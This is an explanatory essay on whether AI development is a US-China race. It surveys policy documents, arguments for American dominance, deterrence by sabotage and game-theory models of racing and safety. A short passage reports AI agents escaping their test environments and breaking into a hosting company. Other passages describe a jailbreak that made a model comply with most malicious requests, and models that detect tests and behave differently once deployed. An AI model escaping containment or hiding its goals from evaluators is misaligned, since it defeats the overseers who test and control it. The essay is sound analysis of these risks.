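# Is AI development a race between the United States and China? The arguments and Europe's case for a third path

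## What the claim of a US-China AI race says

The race framing presents the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between the United States and China that one of them will win. It is the stated view of the US government. *America's AI Action Plan*, the national strategy the Trump administration released in July 2025, opens by declaring that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. President Trump made the same point in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line as a sign of how firmly the idea has taken hold.

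Leading Democrats share the view. Chuck Schumer, who leads the party in the Senate, has warned that an America behind China on AI would "fall behind everywhere". Arbel and Tokson (2026), both law professors, cite the warning to disagree with it in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They worry about how politicians use the race framing when deciding how far to regulate AI companies. It also bears on who may buy advanced chips, and on whether rivals can work together to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control.

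### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A frontier model from two years ago would no longer count as one.

To train and run such models, developers need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also includes the software that manages the hardware. Compute is probably the ingredient of AI that governments can control most easily, because customs officers can stop a shipment of chips but not an idea. This is why governments' export controls matter, meaning legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models abroad.

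Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. If that gap holds, within about a year anyone with enough compute will be able to do most of what a leading company can do today.

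The race is supposedly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field; Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Neither term has a precise threshold. Rendall and colleagues define AGI as matching the most competent humans, while Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, require only that a system can automate most human tasks. A few researchers hold that AGI already exists. If they are right, the world has passed one of the proposed finish lines without anyone winning a final victory, and those who still see a race must treat superintelligence as its end.

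### Three claims in one word

People who call AI a race usually make three claims at once:

- a description: the United States and China are pursuing the same goal;
- a prediction: whoever reaches it first gains a lasting advantage;
- a prescription: one's own side should therefore put speed first.

Two companies looking for a drug against the same disease fit the description of a race, even if finishing first would gain them little. Suppose any chemist can copy the molecule and the law grants no patent on it. The first company will then profit from its lead for only a few months, and neither company has a reason to skimp on trials.

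In another case, a patent would still give the inventor a twenty-year monopoly, but only one company is looking for the drug because the other is content to make cheap generics. The prediction holds, since finding the drug would bring the monopoly, but the description fails because the companies aren't competing. The company that is looking can therefore take its time. If there were no rival and no patent, but patients were dying every week, the company should hurry in order to save lives rather than to win.

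Even together, the description and the prediction do not establish the prescription. Two companies may be chasing the same patent, for example, while haste makes it more likely that the winner's drug poisons patients. Moving from "they are racing us for a lasting prize" to "speed first" requires a further premise, that hurrying improves one's prospects by more than it adds to the danger. Advocates of racing seldom state that premise separately, and much of the dispute is about whether it is true.

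The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) made all three claims within a few pages of its 2021 *Final Report* to Congress and the White House. In the executive summary, the commission called China "organized, resourced, and determined to win this contest". It wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages", and concluded that the US government must organise to win. Its recommendations were still milder than "speed first". It wanted more money and talent, but also reliable, well-tested systems and a public commitment that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since made the stronger claim, quoted by Arbel and Tokson, that America has to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behaviour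 matches what people want from it.

The prediction also has a modest and an extreme version. In the modest version, the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets the world's technical standards and gains broad economic and military benefits. The Trump administration made this prediction in the introduction to its Action Plan, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, excerpted with comments in *Noteworthy* (2025). In the extreme version, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals.

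Amadori and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the extreme version. Once AI can do AI research, each advance speeds up the next and the leader's margin grows. The leader then uses that margin to build weapons and defences that no rival can match. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an influential proponent whom they quote, finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Much of the case for US leadership rests on this version. Frontier models are 3 to 12 months ahead of open-weight models, which is a commercial edge on the modest version but could be decisive on the extreme one.

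### Race, arms race and economic competition

A race in the ordinary sense has a finish line, and the order in which competitors cross it determines who gets what. An arms race need not have a finish line. Two states build up weapons because each fears the other's, and they continue until one gives up, both agree to stop, or they fight. In economic competition, rivals sell to the same customers and often to each other, and several can do well at once.

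According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a single weapon system. They agree that the competition could include an arms race in military uses of AI. Many prefer the broader term "technology race", and some model the competition as a hybrid that combines the mutual fear of a nuclear arms race with the reward for finishing first in a patent race.

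American officials have disagreed about the most popular comparison for the AI race, the space race. In 2021 the commissioners of NSCAI wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". Four years later the Trump administration wrote, in a passage excerpted by CNAS, that the United States and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". Arbel and Tokson agree with the commissioners, because the space race ended with a flag on the Moon and they see no such moment in AI. They think an American lead in AI is worth having in the same way as a lead in any other global industry.

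The choice of word matters because each word suggests a different policy. If the contest is a race with a finish line, that can justify developing AI as fast as possible. If it is an arms race, the usual remedies are deterrence and treaties. If it is economic competition, governments can invest in their industries and keep regulating them as they do medicines or cars.

### From China's 2017 plan to America's 2025 plan

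China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote of building China's "first-mover advantage". China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion renminbi. The State Council also admitted that China still lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Much of the plan concerns industrial upgrading, an ageing population, medical care, pensions and social stability. The plan is competitive, but its goals are mostly economic and social, and it does not show whether China also aims to be first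 to AGI.

The American answer came in March 2021 from NSCAI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission found that America's once dominant head start had shrunk to a few years, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). It asked for non-defence spending on AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and to coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment with its allies. But NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* argued that the country could compete "without ending collaborative AI research", and proposed a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on science and technology.

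On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the means of making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out the rules. The department added certain high-performance chips to its control list. It also required licences for items bound for Chinese supercomputers and for equipment bound for factories in China that made chips beyond set thresholds. For logic chips, the threshold was a manufacturing process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer. Officials would deny licences by default if a Chinese company owned the factory. Americans also needed a licence to support factories in China that made such chips.

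The department gave mainly military reasons, citing weapons of mass destruction, faster battlefield decisions and autonomous military systems, though it also cited human rights abuses. This is the logic of an arms race, in which one side tries to deny the other the inputs to its weapons. But one official, Thea Rozman Kendler, also mentioned that China seeks to become a world leader in AI by 2030, a target date the State Council set in 2017.

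In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described a race in the strict sense, with AGI as the finish line. Rendall and colleagues quote its recommendation for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to get there.

In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2025, four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. People drew opposite lessons from this. In an essay on DeepSeek and export controls, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, wrote that companies in the democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". Arbel and Tokson take this short gap as evidence that leads do not last. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods,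 but by releasing o1 it showed competitors that the approach worked, and they turned their efforts to it.

R1 is good evidence that in early 2025 a follower could catch up quickly. It is weaker evidence against the extreme version of the prediction, in which leads become lasting only once AI does much of the research itself. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of that change have arguably begun.

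The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". In its summary of the plan, the administration promises to remove "red tape", to build data centres and the power supply for them, and to export American AI to allies while closing loopholes in the chip controls. This was a change in export policy. The Biden administration had proposed worldwide rules on access to compute in January 2025, and Trump rescinded them. Janet Egan of CNAS said the new approach actively promotes American technology overseas, whereas the old one relied mainly on restriction. Her colleague Caleb Withers observed that Chinese open-weight models were at that point ahead of American ones in both capability and use. The administration wants America to have the most powerful systems and the rest of the world to build on them. It calls both of these contests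 the race, although a country could win one without winning the other.

### What critics and Europeans object to

Critics of the race framing dispute different claims. Arbel and Tokson mostly deny the prediction, because they think AI knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last, and they add that talk of a race may start one. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that superintelligence would give one state dominance, but they reject the prescription because, by hurrying, the United States might lose, stumble into a war, or build something that nobody can control. They also doubt the description, since China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Another criticism, made in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), is that politicians and industry leaders invoke the arms race to resist regulation at home and to keep international agreements weak.

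A third path means any European AI policy that avoids alignment with, or dependence on, either power. Europeans who argue for one object that describing AI as a contest between Washington and Beijing makes everyone else a bystander, a customer or a battleground, and reduces Europe's decision to whose technology to buy. They can point to the American plan, since the administration wants to "ensure our allies are building on American technology". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, who favours extending America's advantage, saw a tension between that aim and public talk of dominance. He noted that foreign capitals were anxious about depending on US cloud providers and feared Washington would use that dependence against them, as it had in trade. The European positions differ, but none requires the race framing to be false, because a country that depends on the winner has more to fear if the two powers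 really are competing for a lasting advantage.

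## Why some hold that the United States must win

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the fullest public cases for an American victory in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the series brought talk of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence out of Silicon Valley and into the mainstream. Amodei has made a similar argument since his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, though he emphasizes chips more and, since September 2026, also wants the leading companies to slow down. The Trump administration agrees that America must win, mostly for economic and military reasons.

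The case rests on four arguments: AI that does AI research could turn a short lead into lasting dominance; AI is becoming a source of military and cyber power; an authoritarian state should not set the terms of the technology; and a secure lead would give the leader time to make AI safe. Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, someone who doubts that a lead of a few months can bring world dominance may still want democracies to be the first to find security flaws in their own software.

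### From a lead of months to dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. A lead of a few months might bring such lasting dominance if AI takes over AI research. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and the useful work their AI can do doubles every year. The leader's AI can then always do about 1.4 times as much. If AI takes over the research and each doubling takes only a month, the same six-month lag amounts to six doublings, and the leader's AI can do 64 times as much.

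Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. At ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of technology, which is about the lead he thinks the US-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner says even a lead of months might be enough, but only if AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman within those months.

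Amodei was more tentative. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China could not get them, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and he saw "at least the possibility" that this lead would become durable. His company, Anthropic, has since described how that could happen in *2028* (2026). More chips allow more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and better algorithms get more out of every chip. Anthropic wants the democracies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

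All this assumes that the leader can keep its methods secret, which Aschenbrenner himself doubted. He wrote that the recipe for a frontier model "could be conveyed in a one-hour call" and that China could easily infiltrate American labs. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing so on a large scale. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other states can distil models or steal weights and algorithms. In the example above, the follower would erase the 64-fold lead at once by copying the leader's weights.

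The argument can survive this in a different form, because nobody can copy chips over a network. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, so a country that stole the best American model could run only a ninth as many copies of it. Parrack also estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart would do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly what one would expect if research speed rose with the square root of compute. That advantage would add up over several years, but a few months would be far from enough to decide the contest.

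Leaks may also matter less in future than they did when DeepSeek caught up with o1. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, although their spies can still steal the weights. Open-weight models follow the models companies release, so a company that keeps its best system for its own research could be further ahead than the published gap suggests.

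As Amadori and colleagues point out, people who believe in dominance through AI also assume that whoever builds superintelligence can keep it under control. I think this is their least secure premise. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume this of an AI powerful enough to sweep aside every other source of national strength. A short lead would be decisive only if the system were very powerful, and the more powerful the system, the harder it is to be confident of controlling it.

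### Military and cyber power

AI could change the military balance even if no country gains a decisive strategic advantage. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre that holds the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign ten million each to military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. He thinks a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that American military and intelligence leadership "may turn on our ability to win the AI frontier".

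The evidence is strongest for cyber power. Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Mozilla used it to fix more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Even a lead of months is useful in this field, because defenders can repair their software before attackers get the same tool.

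Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent: better sensors would find submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. But a country with a two-year lead in AI would still have to manufacture such weapons and train its troops to use them. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 already had its weapons and trained troops when the war began.

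The United States would also be competing with a country that is very good at building things. Aschenbrenner notes that in a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Amodei wrote in 2025 that if the two countries had equally good AI, China's industrial base and focus on military uses could help it take a commanding lead. This gives Americans a reason to want better models than China's, but also a reason to doubt that better models are enough. Bauschard asks why energy, minerals, alliances and logistics should count for so little.

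Nuclear weapons make the conversion even harder. An attacker has to find or intercept nearly all of them, because the defender can retaliate with only a few. A government that expects to lose its deterrent soon also has a motive to strike while it can. Aschenbrenner concedes this and calls the early incentives for first strikes "tremendous".

### Who sets the terms

Dictators have always needed people to carry out repression, and police and soldiers sometimes refuse. Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. Aschenbrenner describes robotic police who obey a single leader, and lie detectors good enough to expose any disloyalty. Such a dictatorship might never end. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world in which people can still correct their mistakes. He doesn't base his argument on American values being superior.

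China's record supports the worry. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the security services combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. But the example also shows that an American victory would change little inside China, because the government does not need the world's best model to watch its own citizens. To prevent such surveillance, the United States would have to keep capable AI out of China altogether. Amodei says this is not his aim, and that he wants to deny China military dominance but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. The argument is therefore mainly about what China could impose on other countries or sell to their rulers.

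Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries and reject the use of AI for repression. Other countries could join once they met its standards. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amadori and colleagues quote, he hoped that the democracies' advantage might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which the confidence felt in the year the Soviet Union collapsed would last.

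But a democracy with superintelligence could also abuse it. Amodei wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, and he worries that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists authoritarian power grabs among the dangers of a US national project to build advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt. If they and Amodei are right, the limits on the winner's power matter as much as who wins. Citizens of other countries have a further reason to care about those limits, because they cannot vote in US elections.

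### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner thinks the developers of superintelligence may have to stop for, say, six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control it. They could do so and stay ahead if they had a two-year lead, but he expects they would race on if their lead were only two months. He also thinks that once America was clearly going to win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI.

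Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, adds that Chinese labs are less careful than American ones. It says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested one version of DeepSeek's R1 with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

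A lead does make such a pause possible, but someone still has to decide to pause, and there are good reasons to expect that no one will. American companies also compete with each other. If Anthropic stopped for six months, OpenAI might well pass it before any Chinese lab did. No one knows exactly how large the lead is, and Barnett and Scher list measuring it among the open research questions. A government unsure whether it has two years or two months will be tempted to plan for two months. Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is worse than imperfect alignment also leaves little room for using a lead to work on alignment.

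In September 2026 the question became practical. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) responded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace.

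When prominent developers proposed using some of the lead for safety, as advocates had said a leader would, others invoked the race against them. President Trump's posts that week about whoever wins AI ran counter to the proposal, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised his instinct. Parrack notes that OpenAI did pause training and cancel a release, which is some evidence that a leader will slow down for safety, but it did so after things had gone wrong. Anthropic's immediate commitment was to give outside evaluators continuing access to its work, which is useful but does not by itself slow development.

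Slowing down might set the United States back less than its opponents fear. Under Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, America has nine units of compute for each one China has. If each country uses half a unit for research, America has 8.5 units left for everything else and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. The calculation treats American compute as a single pool, although rival companies own it, and it fails if China gets around the export controls. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates want would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%, against a tenfold American advantage in compute.

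### Restraint without verification

Advocates of racing reply that a careful country that holds back alone gives the advantage to a less careful one. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. By December, however, he supported a pause, but only if it was global, verifiable and included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. He rated the chances "very low" but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

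Aschenbrenner thinks each side would be strongly tempted to cheat on an AI treaty, because a few months' secret work could be decisive. Under the arms control of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. He thinks an AI treaty would be more like one that had cut both arsenals to zero, where the first to cheat would have dominated the other. His pessimism about treaties therefore depends on his argument about dominance, because if a lead of months is not decisive, a cheat gains less and an agreement is easier to keep.

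The reply is convincing against a unilateral halt, but few people propose one. The campaign group Pause AI wants an enforceable treaty that China also signs, and Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. The reply is weaker against the idea that the leader should slow down. If Anthropic is right that Chinese labs keep up partly by distilling American models, a slower American frontier would give them less to copy. They would narrow the gap but find it harder to pull ahead.

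The four arguments also don't require America to put speed first, since one can accept everything Amodei says about China and still want American labs to go more slowly. Anthropic itself dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company wants democracies to adopt AI faster, but it also relies heavily on slowing China down through tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei's September essay proposed a slower frontier and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling. He believed such measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years (Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

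China does not see these measures as defensive. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to restrict it. The newspaper has its own reasons to print this, but a government that thinks its rival wants lasting superiority does have less reason to let in inspectors. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further, arguing that Aschenbrenner's account makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. In 2024 he wrote of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership woke up to AGI, and urged Americans to assume that it would.

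### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief who chaired NSCAI) and Alexandr Wang, argues instead that a great power facing the prospect of a rival's dominance will try to wreck the rival's project first. In a line that Amadori and colleagues quote, it compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

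They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If American intelligence learned that China was about to let AI take over its AI research, Washington would threaten to disable the data centres involved, perhaps by a cyberattack and in the last resort by a missile. Beijing could make the same threat against American data centres. Since each side would expect to lose its project if it bid for dominance, neither would try. Barnett and Scher acknowledge two advantages: the threat alone could slow AI development, and the two governments would need to cooperate only a little.

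Their main criticism is that this is stable only while each side can see what the other is doing and can attack it. Both conditions probably hold today, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. That may change if developers learn to do more with fewer chips. It is also unclear what should trigger an attack, because a lab hands over its research to AI gradually, without any single event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Attacking too early could start a needless war, and attacking too late would fail to prevent dominance. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high, the same rating they give to a US national project.

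A further problem is that labs must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet exposed enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage them. Aschenbrenner wants to lock down American labs so that China cannot steal their work. The more secure the labs become, the less China can see and the less it can rely on sabotage, which gives it a reason to act while it still can. Barnett and Scher would prefer to use the stand-off as a step towards an agreement with verification. This could work, because a government that can watch a rival's data centres closely enough to threaten them can also check much of what the rival has promised.

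## What models and simulation games predict about races

Advocates of racing say that holding back is foolish if China won't. Some critics reply that talk of a race makes China less likely to hold back. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows that either side can be right, depending on the conditions.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives the results for either country, with higher numbers being better.

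| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

A government certain that its rival will hold back should hold back too, because 4 is better than 3. If it is certain its rival will race, it should race, because 2 is better than 0. When it is unsure, its best choice depends on p, the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better when p is above 2/3.

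Suppose American officials put p at 80%. Holding back is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so they hold back. If a run of speeches convinces them that China is bent on winning, and their estimate falls to 50%, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they race even though nothing has changed in China. But if Chinese officials notice and reason the same way, they will race as well, and what the speeches claimed about China will have become true. Both countries then get 2 instead of the 4 they would have had if both had held back.

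Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would gain lasting dominance, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any probability p. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments would still be better off if neither raced, with 4 each instead of 2, but reassurance can't bring that about, because each would race even if it were certain that the other would not. Alarming speeches about the rival don't change the outcome either, since both would race anyway. Changing the payoffs would help. If inspectors could detect cheating and other countries could impose a penalty worth more than 1 point, racing alone would again be worth less than 4 and the game would be a stag hunt.

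The race framing can therefore do damage by making a government think its rival is less likely to hold back, or by making the prize look bigger. Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is about the prize. Anyone who believes this claim may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where the choice to race no longer depends on what China intends.

Babic and Wong (2026), who teach at the University of Hong Kong, argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that competition in AI is a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if both cooperate. They point out that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. Anyone can run DeepSeek's open-weight models, and OpenAI shut out Chinese users by choice, not because of a shortage. In their view, the benefits of cooperation are gains from trade and avoiding shared mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because each side overestimates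 the threat from the other.

This argument is persuasive about commercial AI but much less so about military dominance, which two countries cannot both have. Babic and Wong assign no payoffs, so they don't show that cooperating is better than winning alone. Aschenbrenner could accept everything they say about sharing models and still enter 5 in the table as the payoff for winning alone.

### When the prize is dominance

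In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions of those who advocate racing, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that under these same assumptions, a race is too dangerous to be worth running.

A race to superintelligence could lead to war. China would have reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeded, as in deterrence by sabotage. It would have no such reason if it had not noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. America could try to build in secret, but data centres of that size are hard to hide. China might also decide not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and America would have no time to spare for safety.

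The more military power an AI would give the winner, the greater the danger of losing control of it. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Only a sudden jump in capability is likely to bring dominance, since gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Engineers would have very little time to adapt their safeguards to such a jump. If they managed it, the few people in charge of the system would still have the means to overthrow their own government, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race.

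Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs, read so that they match the text, are 10 if both sides hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give a government enough confidence to hold back.

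But the 10 is only an illustration, and another of their examples favors building. In it, an American government thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint, compared with 11% in the first example. The second example leaves out war and the threat to democracy, which would make restraint more attractive. Still, the required confidence depends almost entirely on numbers that nobody has measured.

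The models also assume that governments want to survive rather than to dominate. *America's AI Action Plan* names global dominance as the goal. If a government values dominance for its own sake, its payoff for racing alone rises, possibly enough to turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They follow the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect superintelligence to be an exception because inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. But the companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, so inspectors would have to distinguish a training run for the next product from a forbidden one.

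In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues accept much of this case in their October 2026 paper on the triple risk of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They use no formal model, and they are less sure that a race would provoke an attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself.

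War could also break out even if nobody believed in superintelligence. AI capability is harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles a country has, so each side could enter a crisis expecting to win. One side might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI for what it does, whatever its reasons. AIs with different goals can therefore show the same good behaviour in training and behave very differently afterwards. Leading models can often detect tests, which makes the difference harder to find. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. A race would leave less time and fewer researchers to work on this problem.

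A race also lets the least cautious developer decide whether to go ahead. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead.

### How much safety a race costs

Developers can test a model for a day, a month or a year, so a choice between racing and holding back oversimplifies their decision. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) ask how much safety competing teams would give up.

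In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much ability counts compared with recklessness. If µ is 10, differences in ability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by skipping tests. If µ is close to 0, skipping tests is almost the only way to get ahead.

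A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory. They then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

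Suppose two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, start at 80% safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team drops to 79%, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it and a defeat nothing, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI now fails slightly more often, so it loses 0.005. The cut therefore leaves it 0.003 better off, and the other team reasons in the same way. Both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at 50% safety.

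The race then ends in disaster half the time. Each team can expect 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at total safety.

In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of µ/(en), or total safety if that exceeds 1. Halving enmity to 0.5 in the example removes the danger, because losing to a competent rival is no longer so bad. Adding a third team at full enmity raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, and with five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless. This bears on whether a European competitor would add to the danger. However, if teams know only their own capability and ability counts for a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to come first in a large field.

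The most surprising result concerns information. These are the risks of disaster with two teams, worked out from the formulas:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

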